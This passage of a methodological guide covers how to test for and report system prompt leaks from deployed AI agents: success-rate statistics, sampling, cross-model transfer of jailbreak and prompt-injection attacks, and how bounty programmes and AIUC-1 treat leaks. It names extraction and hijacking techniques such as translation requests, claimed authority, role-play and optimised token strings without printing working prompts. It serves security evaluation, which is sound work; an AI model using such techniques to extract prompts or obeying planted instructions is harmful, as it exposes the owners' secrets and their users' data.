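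If a tester changes technique midway, making ten attempts with one that works 2% of the time and ten with one that works 20% of the time, the expected pooled success rate is 11%, which describes neither technique. If the tester tries the new technique only on the agents that resisted the old one, as in the Nevan experiment described earlier, the new technique's success rate applies only to those harder cases.

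Choosing the best technique from test results also tends to overstate its success rate. If 20 techniques each work 10% of the time and each is tried ten times, there is a 77% chance that at least one will succeed three or more times and so appear to work at least 30% of the time. A fair estimate requires new trials on agents that were not used to choose the technique.

Leaving out failed or unfinished tests can distort the leak rate. A tester who tries 50 agents, gets eight leaks and writes up only the ten most interesting cases, including all eight leaks, can report a rate of 80% instead of 16%. Or suppose 12 of 40 selected agents leak, 18 resist and ten block the tester's account before the test is complete. Leaving out the blocked agents gives a rate of 40% (12/30), but full tests of all 40 could have given anything from 30%, if none of the ten leaked, to 55%, if all of them did. A confidence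 interval around the 40% doesn't account for that uncertainty.

When a person suggests a new approach after an extraction program gets stuck, the result measures the program and the person together. The person may also give more help on agents that seem close to leaking, and the number of attempts doesn't reflect that extra help. Testing 50 agents with one skilled operator still samples only one operator, just as making 100 attempts on one agent samples only one agent.

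### When two success rates can be compared

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets out two conditions that together justify comparing attack success rates: the rates have to estimate quantities that make sense to compare, and each study has to measure its quantity accurately. These conditions apply to rates and comparisons, so one verified extraction, however the tester obtained it, still proves that an agent can leak its system prompt.

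A published comparison of two jailbreaking methods on a Llama 2 model reported success rates of 89% and 31%. The first method sampled 392 replies to each request and counted a success if a reply chosen from among them was harmful. The second got one final reply per request. If each reply has a 1% chance of success, 392 independent tries have a 98% chance of at least one success. The reported rates therefore do not show which method works better per attempt.

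Chouldechova and colleagues also tested the effect of repetition alone. They sent 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak, to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a setting that makes replies highly variable. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. An earlier study reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreaking methods, with about 50 tries each. The five-point gap is uncertain because the two studies used different judges, but much of the apparent success of these methods may come from repetition. A study of a new extraction technique should therefore also repeat a plain request for the prompt as many times as it tries the technique.

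The number of attempts allowed can reverse the ranking of two methods. Feng and colleagues tested two jailbreaking methods on GPT-4.1 mini, and the one that did worse with one attempt did better with 15. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) found a larger reversal on Vicuna, an older open model. They compared a method that rewrites requests with one that uses nested fiction. The rewriting method led by 32 percentage points when it could produce up to 25 replies and the fiction method only one, but trailed by 50 points when both could produce at most five. The researchers also reduced the rewriting method's separate searches from five to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole change.

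Success rates for attacks with equal budgets still can't be compared fairly if different judges scored them. In the same study, translating requests into less common languages succeeded 96.0% of the time when the test looked for refusal phrases, but 2.7% of the time when a language model assessed whether the reply answered the request. On Vicuna, 31 of the 50 final replies just translated the request back into English. A prompt extraction test that only checks for refusals could likewise count a polite description of the furniture shop's services as a leak.

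Using the same judge to score two agents can still bias the comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems with a true success rate of 50% and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, their measured success rates are 60% and 46%.

Repeated attempts make a false alarm more likely. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless replies and its errors are independent, 20 attempts on an agent that never leaks have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm. The chance of finding a real leak grows in the same way, so a success rate that rises with the number of attempts does not by itself show that the successes are real. Nguyen and colleagues recommend checking the judge on the whole procedure, including the selection from many replies, not only on single replies.

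Comparisons are also more precise when both techniques are tested on the same agents, because differences between agents then cancel out. The sample can still be too small to show which technique is better. Suppose technique A extracts a prompt from eight of ten agents, and technique B from only five, all among those eight. The results differ on three agents, each time in A's favour. If the techniques were equally good, three such differences would all favour the same technique a quarter of the time.

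### A test protocol

The following procedure avoids these faults at the cost of more planning and more attempts.

1. **Choose the quantity.** Before the test, write down whether it will estimate the share of agents that leak within a budget or the per-attempt chance, and what counts as a leak.
2. **Fix the sample.** Draw the agents at random from a list and decide how many to test. If about half of them leak, a Wilson interval of plus or minus ten percentage points takes 93 agents, and one of plus or minus five takes 381. Plan any early checks in advance.
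3. **Develop the techniques elsewhere.** Use a separate set of agents to choose the messages, then make no changes during the main test. For an adaptive tester, fix the rules for choosing messages instead.
4. **Give every agent the same budget.** Set limits on attempts, turns per attempt and time. To estimate the per-attempt chance, start each attempt in a new conversation and continue after a success.
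5. **Control human help.** Either allow none or set the same limit for every agent, and record each intervention. If the result is meant to apply to testers in general, use several people and assign agents to them at random.
6. **Add two controls.** Repeat a plain request as often as the main technique on the same agents. Also run the full procedure on models with a blank system prompt, to measure the judge's false alarms.
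7. **Keep every result.** Include refusals, errors, blocked accounts and agents that went offline. Calculate the lowest and highest rates that the incomplete tests allow.
8. **Match the analysis to the design.** For the share of leaking agents, count each agent once and use a Wilson or exact interval. For an average per-attempt chance, group the attempts by agent. In simulations of small grouped samples by Bowyer and colleagues, only a Bayesian model that included the groups gave intervals with the right coverage.

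Making 20 attempts on each of 93 agents requires 1,860 conversations. A tester limited to 200 could make 20 attempts on each of ten agents. If half of them leaked, the interval around that share would be about plus or minus 26 percentage points. Making two attempts on each of 100 agents would narrow the interval to about plus or minus ten points, but it would measure only the share that leak within two attempts. Testing more agents is better for estimating how many leak easily, while making more attempts on each is better for finding out whether a few important agents can withstand a persistent attacker.

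## How far results carry over to other deployed systems

A confidence interval describes other agents only if the tested ones represent them. If a tester draws 93 agents at random from one online store and about half leak, the interval of roughly 40% to 60% applies to the agents in that store but not to agents that banks run behind a customer login. Testing a thousand more agents from the store would not change that.

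### The list behind a sample

A tester who selects agents at random from a list (the sampling frame) can generalise the results to the agents on that list. Generalising to all deployed agents also requires assuming that agents missing from the list leak their system prompts about as often as those on it.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows that a model that never fails on test prompts could still fail on nearly every real message if the two come from different distributions. The kind of message that causes failures might be very rare in the test and very common in use. The same reasoning applies to agents. If a store lists only chat agents and none of them leak, the leak rate among voice agents could still be anything.

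The attempts must also be representative if the tester wants to predict what real attackers would achieve. Kaur compared the prompts in two widely used jailbreak benchmarks with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. The benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real messages. But most of those messages came from ordinary users, so the comparison doesn't show how much the benchmarks differ from real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks.

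### Common ways of choosing targets

Brandel (2025), in *We hacked Y Combinator's AI agents*, reports compromising 7 of 16 publicly accessible agents (44%), all from the spring 2025 batch of Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups. Brandel runs Casco, which sells security tests of AI agents. According to AI Engineer's *How we hacked YC Spring 2025 batch's AI agents*, a write-up of his talk, his team chose agents that were already live, spent up to 30 minutes on each and wanted a striking headline for Casco's launch.

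The 44% is the share of agents that the team "hacked", for example by reading other users' data or running code, though Brandel doesn't define "hacked" exactly. The team began each test by trying to extract the system prompt, but the figure doesn't measure how often that worked.

If the 16 were all the batch's live agents, as the talk suggests, 7 of 16 is a complete count and needs no interval. A Wilson interval of 23% to 67% would make sense only if the batch's agents were a random sample of a larger group, such as all start-ups' agents. Publicly accessible agents may be easier to attack because small teams built them quickly, or harder because strangers have already attacked them.

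Some studies drew their samples from a single store or catalogue. The surveys of custom GPTs covered thousands of applications, but all of them ran on OpenAI's platform, so the results provide little evidence about agents built elsewhere. Serpa and colleagues describe the OpenRouter catalogue as a non-random subset of the available models. The catalogue also counts each model once, regardless of how many deployed agents use it.

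When the AI agent used by Serpa and colleagues had trouble with resistant models, it searched for new targets and extracted system prompts from four more. The researchers rightly left these four out of the main count, because including easier targets found this way would inflate the success rate.

Companies that sell security tests mostly see agents whose owners paid for a test. Those agents may be weaker than average if their owners ordered the test because of an incident, or stronger if their owners take security seriously.

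Testing only agents that are expected to fail can overstate how common leaks are. Suppose 300 of 1,000 agents leak their system prompts, and a tester picks the agents that readily answer off-topic questions. If 80% of the leaking agents and 20% of the others do this, the tester picks 240 leaking agents and 140 others. About 63% of the chosen agents leak, more than twice the 30% rate among all 1,000.

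### Reweighting a lopsided sample

A tester who knows how a sample differs from the market can partly correct for the difference. For example, most of the 20 agents in a sample might use older base models, while 70% of deployed agents use newer ones.

| Base model | Agents tested | Leaked | Leak rate | Share of deployed agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 16 | 14 | 87.5% | 30% |
| Newer | 4 | 1 | 25% | 70% |
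| **All** | **20** | **15** | **75%** | **100%** |

The raw rate is 75% because older models make up 80% of the sample. Reweighting multiplies each group's leak rate by its share of the market:

0.30 × 87.5% + 0.70 × 25% = 44%

This estimate depends mainly on the four agents with newer models, one of which leaked. It would be 61% if two had leaked and 26% if none had. One more or one fewer leak among the older agents would change it by only about two percentage points. The Wilson interval for one leak in four agents runs from 5% to 70%. Replacing the observed 25% with those limits gives a market rate between 29% and 75%, so the market rate could still equal the raw rate.

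The tester could have avoided much of this uncertainty by choosing the sample to match the market. With 14 newer agents and six older ones, and the same leak rates, the standard error would fall from about 15 percentage points to nine. If the sample had no newer agents, the tester could not reweight the results, and the market rate could be anywhere from 26% to 96% given the older agents' result.

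The correction also depends on the share of deployed agents that run on newer models. The reweighted rate would be 56% if that share were 50%, and 31% if it were 90%. An outside tester may not know which base model an agent uses, and the agent's own answer can be wrong, as the JustAsk results on identity showed.

Reweighting corrects only for the differences the tester includes. If all four newer agents had public demos and most deployed agents don't, adjusting for the base model would not remove the resulting bias.

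### Agents that fail together

Two furniture shops might use the same base model, rent the same agent-building platform and copy the same prompt template. If a request to translate the system prompt gets past the platform's filter at one shop, it will probably get past it at the other, so testing the second adds little information.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that models from the same developer, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tended to have similar weaknesses. In a public competition in spring 2025, participants attacked agents running on 22 models, and the organisers then tried successful attacks from each model on the others. The organisers warn that these shared weaknesses could lead to correlated failures across different AI systems.

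The design effect from the previous section, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, also measures how much information a survey loses when agents share a platform. Here m is the number of tested agents per platform, and ρ is the share of total variance that comes from differences between platforms. ρ is 0 if all platforms have the same leak rate, and 1 if the agents on each platform either all leak or all resist. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the formula to the statistician Kish and explains that the width of a confidence interval grows with the square root of the design effect.

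Suppose a tester tries to extract system prompts from 40 agents, ten on each of four platforms, and the correlation between results on the same platform (ρ) is 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 40 agents provide about as much information as seven independent ones (40/5.5). The confidence interval should be about 2.3 times as wide as one that ignores the platforms.

| Sample, with ρ = 0.5 | Design effect | Equivalent number of independent agents |
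|---|---|---|
| 4 platforms, 10 agents each | 5.5 | 7 |
| 4 platforms, 100 agents each | 50.5 | 8 |
| 20 platforms, 2 agents each | 1.5 | 27 |
| 40 platforms, 1 agent each | 1 | 40 |

Testing 400 agents instead of 40 on the same four platforms adds almost no information about other deployed systems, but spreading the original 40 over 20 platforms provides nearly four times as much information as testing them on four.

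The true ρ may be much lower than 0.5. In the 2026 survey of six platforms, leak rates ranged only from 81% to 93.5%, which implies a ρ of at most about 0.04 for those platforms. But with 200 applications per platform, even a ρ of 0.04 gives a design effect of about nine, so the 1,200 applications could carry as little information as about 130 independent ones. A technique that one platform's filter blocks completely could produce a much higher ρ.

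The formula is an approximation. Kaur calls it a "first-order heuristic" for this kind of data and prefers a beta-binomial model, which lets the rate vary from group to group. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which are a "sliding scale" between counting every agent separately and counting each platform once. These standard errors tend to be too small when there are few groups. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives about 50 groups as the usual minimum. It also reports that, with 11 to 20 groups, tests designed to give false positives 5% of the time give them 8% to 12% of the time.

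With only four platforms, treating each platform's leak rate as a single observation is safer. If the rates are 90%, 80%, 30% and 20%, with ten agents on each platform, the overall rate is 55%, and a Wilson interval that ignores the platforms runs from 40% to 69%. An interval based on the four rates, using the t distribution, covers 0% to 100%. Someone choosing between those platforms can still use their individual rates.

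### Tensor Trust's test on real applications

Some researchers have tested whether attacks that work in one setting also work in another. *Tensor Trust* (Toyer, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) collected over 126,000 attacks through an online game. Each player wrote instructions telling GPT-3.5 Turbo to say "access granted" only when someone entered a secret code. Other players, who could see neither the instructions nor the code, tried to gain access by extracting the code from the hidden text and entering it, or by overriding the instructions.

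The researchers then adapted some of the attacks to five real products: ChatGPT, Claude, Bard, Bing Chat and Notion AI. They were trying to get past the products' safety training, not to extract system prompts. For example, they tried to obtain a joke about Kim Jong Un that three of the chatbots had refused to make.

The most systematic part of this test used three attacks that had already shown promise, with ten phrasings of the joke request, on ChatGPT, Claude and Bard. One attack worked reliably on all three chatbots, while the other two did no better than irrelevant text. Getting the chatbots to answer more dangerous requests usually took additional work by hand.

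This test is evidence that an attack from a game can work on a real product, but it can't give a general transfer rate because the researchers chose three attacks that looked promising. It is also weak evidence about prompt extraction because it measured jailbreaking, although Serpa and colleagues cite it as external validation for games in which a model guards a secret. Toyer and colleagues also looked for applications on which to test prompt injection, but they could usually override the system prompts so easily that they didn't need sophisticated attacks.

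Their benchmark for prompt extraction includes a combination of attack and defence only if the attack extracted the code from at least two of three reference models. GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the three, leaked the code in 88% of the 569 cases. GPT-4, which played no part in the selection, leaked it in 31%. The 88% largely reflects how the cases were selected, and neither figure estimates how often ordinary deployed agents leak their prompts.

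### Techniques that work on other models

Most other evidence on transfer comes from attacks that hijack an agent's task, and it may not apply fully to extraction. In Toyer and colleagues' benchmarks, Llama 2 70B resisted 50% of hijacking attacks but only 18% of extraction attacks, possibly because its long, helpful refusals revealed parts of the hidden text.

*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) measured how often an attack that hijacked one model on a task also hijacked another model on the same task. Attacks that succeeded on GPT-5 also succeeded on other models 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for attacks that succeeded on DeepSeek-R1. The paper concludes that attacks that work on the strongest model mostly also work on weaker ones, so an attacker can develop attacks against the strongest model and reuse them on the others.

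Part of this difference comes from the models' different failure rates. Suppose an attack hijacks a strong model on ten tasks out of 100 and a weak model on 40, including the same ten. Then 100% of the successes on the strong model carry over to the weak one, but only 25% carry over in the other direction. A weak target will show high transfer from any source, even if the two models fail for unrelated reasons. A transfer rate is evidence of a shared weakness only if it exceeds the target's ordinary failure rate.

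Attacks that a program optimises for one model transfer less well to others. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) tested GCG, which, like PLeak, uses gradients to choose tokens. The researchers optimised strings of tokens on Qwen3-4B and tried the successful ones on seven other models. Some strings targeted a single task, while others were meant to work on many. The table gives attack success rates for some of the models.

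| Model attacked | Single-task strings | Multi-task strings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |

The strings kept about half of their effect within the Qwen family but mostly failed outside it. An extraction query that a tester tunes on a substitute model might also fail if the deployed agent runs on a model from another family.

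*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which some attacks transferred between models and others did not. Participants made about 272,000 attempts to plant instructions in material that agents would read. Some strategies worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on several model families, but the organisers published 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen and on none of the closed models. Participants could adapt an attack that succeeded on one model for use on another, which may have made attacks look more transferable than they were.

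The success rates differed much more than the strategies did, ranging from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Results also varied between models in the earlier competition, where a single attack template caused policy violations in 58% of the tested scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash but 33% on Llama 3.3 70B.

One verified success on a new system is enough to support the claim that an extraction technique works elsewhere. Claiming that its success rate also holds there requires a representative sample of agents from the new setting. If a translation request extracts prompts from 60% of those in one agent store, and then from a furniture shop's agent outside it, the technique works outside the store, but its success rate among furniture shops could still be 5% or 95%.

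JustAsk offers weaker evidence for the same distinction. Zheng and colleagues list the same skill as the main route to extraction for models as different as OpenAI's o1, Perplexity's Sonar Pro and Qwen3-235B. That suggests the skill gets many models to describe their guidelines, but not how often it would extract a shop's actual prompt. Li and colleagues found that extraction works less well on longer prompts, so success on a short test prompt may not carry over to a longer commercial one on the same model.

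### How results age

A result also applies to an agent as it was when tested. The company can later move the agent to another base model, edit the prompt, add a filter or change the tools. The model's developer can also release a new version, and Serpa and colleagues note that the same model name in a catalogue may later refer to a different version.

Newer models often leak less, as in the Nevan experiment, but there are exceptions. In that experiment, GPT-5 did not reveal the code, but the later GPT-5.1 did. In the Raccoon benchmark, instructions not to disclose the prompt worked much less well on the January 2024 release of GPT-3.5 Turbo than on the November 2023 release.

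Even accurate results can go out of date before publication. Brandel tested the Y Combinator agents in mid-April 2025 and published on 27 May. The companies had fixed the flaws by then, so the 7 of 16 figure describes the agents only as they were in April.

Low leak rates also become outdated as attackers learn. Over nine weeks, Tensor Trust's players moved from simple direct requests to an effective role-play attack and then to a rare token that confused GPT-3.5 Turbo. Dziemian and colleagues point out that recent adaptive attacks get past defences previously reported to have a 0% attack success rate. The researchers plan to repeat their competition every quarter with new scenarios and models.

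How long a survey stays useful depends on how often the tested agents change. If each agent had a 10% chance per month of a change to its model, prompt or filters, 53% would be unchanged after six months (0.9⁶) and 28% after a year. The overall leak rate could stay the same if the changes balanced out, but the tester would have to test again to find out.

A second test can mislead if it is small. If four of 20 attempts on the furniture shop's agent succeed in March and one of 20 in June, the shop may have improved its defences. But even if nothing had changed, chance would split the five successes at least this unevenly between the two tests about a third of the time.

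### What one leak establishes

A verified leak shows that the tested version of the agent can disclose its prompt, and a later fix doesn't make the leaked text secret again. If part of that text comes from a shared template, such as the standard introduction to custom GPTs, the leak also reveals that part of every other prompt built on the template.

Serpa and colleagues note that one leak proves nothing about other models. But related models often share weaknesses, so a leak is still a good reason to test other agents on the same platform.

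One leak proves that extraction is possible, but it is weak evidence of how often attempts succeed. If it is the only leak in many attempts, it can even be evidence of a low rate. Kaur makes this point about harmful replies, and it applies equally to prompts. Suppose one of 100 independent attempts on the furniture shop's agent succeeds. That result is about 100 times more likely if each attempt has a 5% chance of success than if each has a 10% chance, so it is strong evidence against the higher rate.

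A failure to extract anything is stronger evidence that an agent doesn't leak if the procedure is good at finding leaks. Kaur recommends measuring how good it is with a positive control, a system known to have the weakness. Suppose a tester starts with a 50% estimate that the shop's agent would leak to a skilled attacker. If the tester's procedure works on 90% of agents known to leak, never gives a false alarm and fails on the shop's agent, the estimate should fall to 9%. If the procedure works on only 20% of such agents, the estimate should fall only to 44%. These figures assume that the procedure works as well on the shop's agent as on the controls, which is doubtful if the controls use older base models.

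## How to report and disclose the results

A reader who sees the headline "8 of 10 voice agents leak their prompts" will probably conclude that most voice agents leak and that the testers recovered whole, genuine prompts. A test of ten agents rarely supports either conclusion. Here is a full statement of an invented test that could have led to that headline:

> Between 3 and 14 August 2026, a company that sells tests of voice agents tried to extract system prompts from ten phone agents. It chose 12 at random from 60 public demonstration lines on one platform's website, but two no longer answered. An automated caller with one synthetic voice made 20 calls in English to each agent, with up to ten turns per call, and continued after a success. Five of the ten agents each gave the same distinctive sentence about their instructions in at least two separate calls (95% Wilson interval for the lines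 on that list: 24–76%). These disclosures occurred in 23 of the 200 calls. The owner of one of these agents confirmed that the sentence was in its prompt. Three other agents described rules they might follow, and two disclosed nothing. In a check on 100 transcripts with known answers, the company's reviewers missed four of 50 leaks and raised no false alarms. The company recovered no more than a few sentences from any agent. The test does not show how often agents on other platforms, or agents that serve real customers, would leak.

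The headline figure of eight includes five agents that repeated a sentence and three that described their rules. The descriptions may be accurate, but a model with no system prompt could give similar ones. An honest summary would be "Five of ten demonstration phone agents on one platform repeated what seems to be a line of their instructions".

The interval doesn't account for the two lines that no longer answered. The rate among all 12 would be 42% if neither leaked and 58% if both did.

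### What to include

The following list is a recommendation based on the faults in the published studies, not an existing standard.

1. Name the list that the agents came from, its date and its length, and explain how the tester chose from it.
2. Give the dates of the first and last attempt on each agent, and the version of the base model and the application. If the versions are unknown, say so.
3. Define success, and don't mix extraction with other kinds of attack, as HouYi's 86% rate does.
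4. State the number of attempts per agent, the turns per attempt, the rule for stopping and any help from a person.
5. Describe each class of technique, such as translation or claimed authority, and give the number of attempts and successes for each. The vendor needs the exact wording, but most readers don't.
6. Explain who or what judged the replies, and how often that judge was wrong on known prompts and on models with a blank prompt.
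7. List every agent that the tester selected and then left out, and every refusal, blocked account, technical error and transferred call.
8. Give counts before percentages. Add an interval if the tester chose the agents at random, and name the group it applies to.
9. For voice agents, add the language, the caller's voice, the transcription software and its error rate, and say whether recordings exist.
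10. Say who paid for the test, and whether the tester sells tests, filters or insurance for such agents.

Serpa and colleagues follow much of this list in their study of 363 models. They fixed the set of models before they began, gave the result for every model, and reported the 50 that resisted separately from the 17 that they could not test. Their software timestamped each exchange and never counted a technical error as a success. Many studies leave out techniques that failed, but Serpa and colleagues list 13 families of technique from the last stage of the work, 12 of which extracted nothing.

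The paper still has gaps. It gives 6 October 2026 both as the date of the list the researchers fixed before testing and as the date they closed their records after testing. Readers therefore can't tell when each model was tested, which matters because vendors update models. The abstract's total of 300 successes also includes four models from outside the list. Dividing that total by 363 gives 83% instead of 82%. This error is small, but it could be large in a smaller study.

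The title is a bigger problem because it begins "Eight in Ten LLMs", which will look like a population rate to people who read no further. The paper states that the audit "does not estimate a population rate".

### Existing guidance

In its entry on system prompt leakage, OWASP advises developers to keep credentials and permission structures out of the prompt, enforce important limits in separate software, and check the model's output with an independent system. The entry doesn't specify a test or a format for results.

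According to Serpa and colleagues, NIST's Generative AI Profile treats prompt injection as an information-security risk and recommends red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, from the Singapore government agency IMDA, includes the system prompt among the components to test for data leakage and gives steps for deciding how much to test and where to set thresholds. Both documents support testing for leaks, but testers still have to decide how to report a leak rate across many agents.

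Bug bounty programmes, in which companies pay outsiders for reports of security flaws, come closer to a standard format for reporting a single leak. As of December 2024, Microsoft's bounty rules for its Copilot assistant called for clear steps that reproduce the flaw on the latest version, a description of the attack and the conversation ID. The ID is especially useful in reports of prompt extraction because the company can use it to find the conversation in its logs and compare the reply with the prompt in use at the time.

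Reproducing a leak is harder than reproducing an ordinary software flaw. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* explains that language models give varying outputs, and that multi-turn conversations and differences in system prompts make reports harder to check. OpenAI (2026) considers attacks in which third-party text hijacks a user's agent only if they work at least 50% of the time, but it does not apply this rule to prompt extraction.

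Applying the same threshold to extraction would exclude serious leaks. *The Prompt-Injection Bug Bounty* (2026), a post on the personal blog tianpan.co, argues that a 50% rule would reject most real findings about prompt injection, and mentions an attack that succeeds 8% of the time. If a request extracted a prompt in 8% of independent attempts, someone who tried it 20 times would have an 81% chance of succeeding at least once. Reporting the number of successes and attempts, such as "8 of 100 conversations", lets the vendor judge this risk without a cut-off.

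### Why people disagree about severity

OWASP says that a system prompt "should not be considered a secret" and that developers should not use it as a security control. If a customer can learn from the prompt how to exceed a transaction limit, the real fault is that the application relied on the model to enforce the limit. Hiding the exact words also protects little, because attackers can infer many rules from the agent's behaviour.

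Anthropic and xAI act partly on this view when they publish prompts, although Anthropic leaves some tool descriptions out.

Other companies treat prompts as trade secrets. A competitor could copy a carefully tested prompt into its own agent and save months of work. OWASP's argument doesn't cover this harm, because copying a prompt requires no security flaw beyond the leak. Trade secret law generally protects information only if the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so an agent that recites its prompt to anyone who asks could weaken the owner's claim.

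Researchers also argue that a leaked prompt makes later attacks easier, and OWASP accepts this. In one of its scenarios, an attacker extracts a prompt that forbids offensive content, external links and running code. The attacker then writes a prompt injection that gets around those rules and runs code on the company's system.

The evidence for this effect is limited. A recovered prompt seemed to help in Li and colleagues' experiment, but the wording of the attack messages also differed in other ways. A better experiment would give two groups of testers the same number of attempts, one with the true prompt and the other with only a description of how the agent behaves. If both groups did equally well, OWASP would be right that the exact words add little.

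Much of the disagreement over prompt leaks disappears once people specify what the prompt contains. Serpa and colleagues illustrate this with a random code. If the code has no stated meaning in the prompt, a leak only shows that the model disobeyed an instruction. If the same code is labeled as an API key, which lets software use a paid service, a thief could run up charges on the owner's account. If it is labeled as a code that opens a customer database, the leak could lead to a data breach.

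The table applies the same reasoning to the furniture shop.

| Text recovered from the shop's agent | Possible harm | What the shop should do |
|---|---|---|
| Its role and tone | Very little, although a competitor could copy it | Nothing urgent |
| "Offer store credit before you offer a refund" | Customers learn to turn down the credit and wait for the refund | Decide whether the policy is acceptable if customers know it |
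| A refund limit that only the prompt enforces | Customers may talk the agent into a larger refund | Enforce the limit in the payment system |
| A key for a paid mapping service | Strangers use the service at the shop's expense | Replace the key immediately |
| An employee's home address | Harassment or other misuse | Remove the address and tell the employee |

A severity rating should describe the recovered text, and the report should give the success rate separately. A 1% chance of leaking a database password can matter more than a 90% chance of leaking a greeting. The owner should remove a password from the prompt even if every extraction attempt fails.

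### What bug bounty programmes pay for

Most bounty programmes also base their decisions on what the prompt contains. Google (2023) accepted reports of prompt extraction only if the extracted text held sensitive information. YesWeHack's *Testing AI-powered systems at scale via Bug Bounty, part 2* lists a case from the company's programmes in which extraction exposed business logic, API keys and access credentials.

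Programmes differ more over how they treat prompts that contain nothing sensitive. HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for others, lists system prompt leaks as technical security flaws in its *AI Bug Bounty*, but its *AI Security Bounty Engagement Help Guide* rates a leak of non-sensitive instructions as low severity. 0DIN, a Mozilla programme that buys reports on many companies' models, pays its lowest price for prompt extraction, according to its *Program Scope*.

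| Programme or proposal | Treatment of an extracted prompt |
|---|---|
| Google, October 2023 | Accepted only if it contains sensitive information |
| Microsoft, December 2024 | Typically no reward for a supposed prompt that the model made up |
| OpenAI, March 2026 | Accepts flaws that expose proprietary information, without mentioning system prompts |
| 0DIN, June 2026 | $100, but "N/A" for every model on its list |
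| HackerOne guide | Low severity and $500 if the prompt is not sensitive |
| tianpan.co | Medium severity, even if the prompt is not sensitive |

0DIN offers $15,000 for extracting a model's weights, while its listed price for a system prompt is $100. The "N/A" entries suggest that the $100 is not available for the models on the list. The entry for Cohere's Command R links to the company's public documentation on preambles, its name for system prompts.

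A low payment for reporting a leak doesn't mean the leak is harmless. A company that already expects its prompts to leak gains little from another example, but a shop that finds its mapping key in a public collection might have paid well for a warning. Large AI developers also run most of the programmes in the table, and their prompts may contain fewer carelessly included secrets than those of small businesses.

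Microsoft excluded invented prompts, so a report needs evidence that the text is genuine, such as the same distinctive sentence from separate conversations. Microsoft also didn't normally reward prompt injections whose output only the attacker sees, a category that includes many extractions. It paid $4,000 to $30,000 for flaws it rated important or critical, and nothing for moderate or low ones.

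### Whether AIUC-1 requires extraction tests

AIUC-1 is a voluntary standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which also arranges insurance for them. ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic speech and voice agents, says certification under the standard made insurance available for voice agents on its platform.

The standard requires adversarial testing, but its main requirements don't mention system prompts. LatticeFlow's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* lists the 49 requirements in the January 2026 version. Four of them could apply to a leaked prompt:

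| Requirement | What it covers |
|---|---|
| A004 | Preventing the agent from leaking trade secrets or confidential information |
| B001 | Testing by qualified third parties against adversarial messages and prompt injection |
| B003 | Limiting public disclosure of technical details that could help an attacker |
| B009 | Limiting outputs that expose sensitive or excess information |

Whether a leaked prompt breaches A004 or B009 depends on how an auditor interprets "confidential" and "excess". Aguardic's *AIUC-1 Security Controls*, a template from a company that sells compliance software, applies B009 to any output that reveals the system prompt and rates it critical. This is the vendor's own interpretation and is far stricter than HackerOne's.

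Limebear's *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust* gives a slightly higher total of 51 requirements, with 130 more detailed controls under them. The summary includes a safeguard against exposing credentials or secrets, which LatticeFlow does not list separately. That safeguard would clearly cover a password in a system prompt, but it might not cover a rule about store credit.

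Limebear, who works for ElevenLabs, says that the company's agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, and that certified companies repeat technical tests every quarter. He doesn't say how many of the tests tried to extract a system prompt or how many of those succeeded. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) says the standard leaves the details of adversarial testing to the auditor and the company. Mindgard sells such testing, so it has an interest in encouraging more of it.

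A buyer can't tell from a certificate alone whether the auditor tried to extract the system prompt. An auditor may well try, since the scenarios that Mindgard describes include attempts to extract data. The buyer should ask which agent, model version and tools the auditor tested, how many times the auditor tried to extract the prompt, and what the auditor recovered.

A platform's certificate is even less informative about a customer's agent. Limebear says companies building on ElevenLabs' platform start with up to 75% of the certification requirements met. If the furniture shop built its phone agent there, it would still write its own system prompt, so the platform's tests could not show whether that prompt contained a password or whether the agent would read it out.

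Mindgard also reports that critics see a conflict of interest because AIUC writes the standard, approves the auditors and earns money from the related insurance. AIUC's founders reply that losses on certified agents would reduce its income, which gives it a reason to be strict. Either way, a report that relies on an AIUC-1 result should mention these financial ties.

### Permission and terms of service

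The simplest way to get permission is to ask the agent's owner in writing and agree on dates, a maximum number of attempts and a contact for urgent problems. A bounty programme can also give permission, but only within its rules. Microsoft's programme had a safe harbour policy, which is a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. Microsoft told researchers to use test accounts, stay out of other people's data, avoid heavy automated traffic and obey the service's terms.

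Permission from one company may not cover the others involved. For example, a furniture shop might rent its agent from a platform that uses another company's base model. The shop can agree to a test of its own prompt, but the platform's terms may still forbid automated probing. OpenAI similarly requires tests involving MCP, a standard way to connect models to outside tools, to comply with the terms of any third parties.

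Testers without permission also risk unreliable results. Under another AIUC-1 requirement, B004, companies must detect and prevent unauthorised probing. A company that complies may block the tester partway through, and the report would then have to record the test of that agent as incomplete.

During a phone test, the voice agent may transfer the call to an employee, who then has to deal with it while real customers wait. Some places also require everyone on a call to consent to being recorded. The tester should agree with the owner on how to handle transfers and recording before the first call.

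### Telling the vendor

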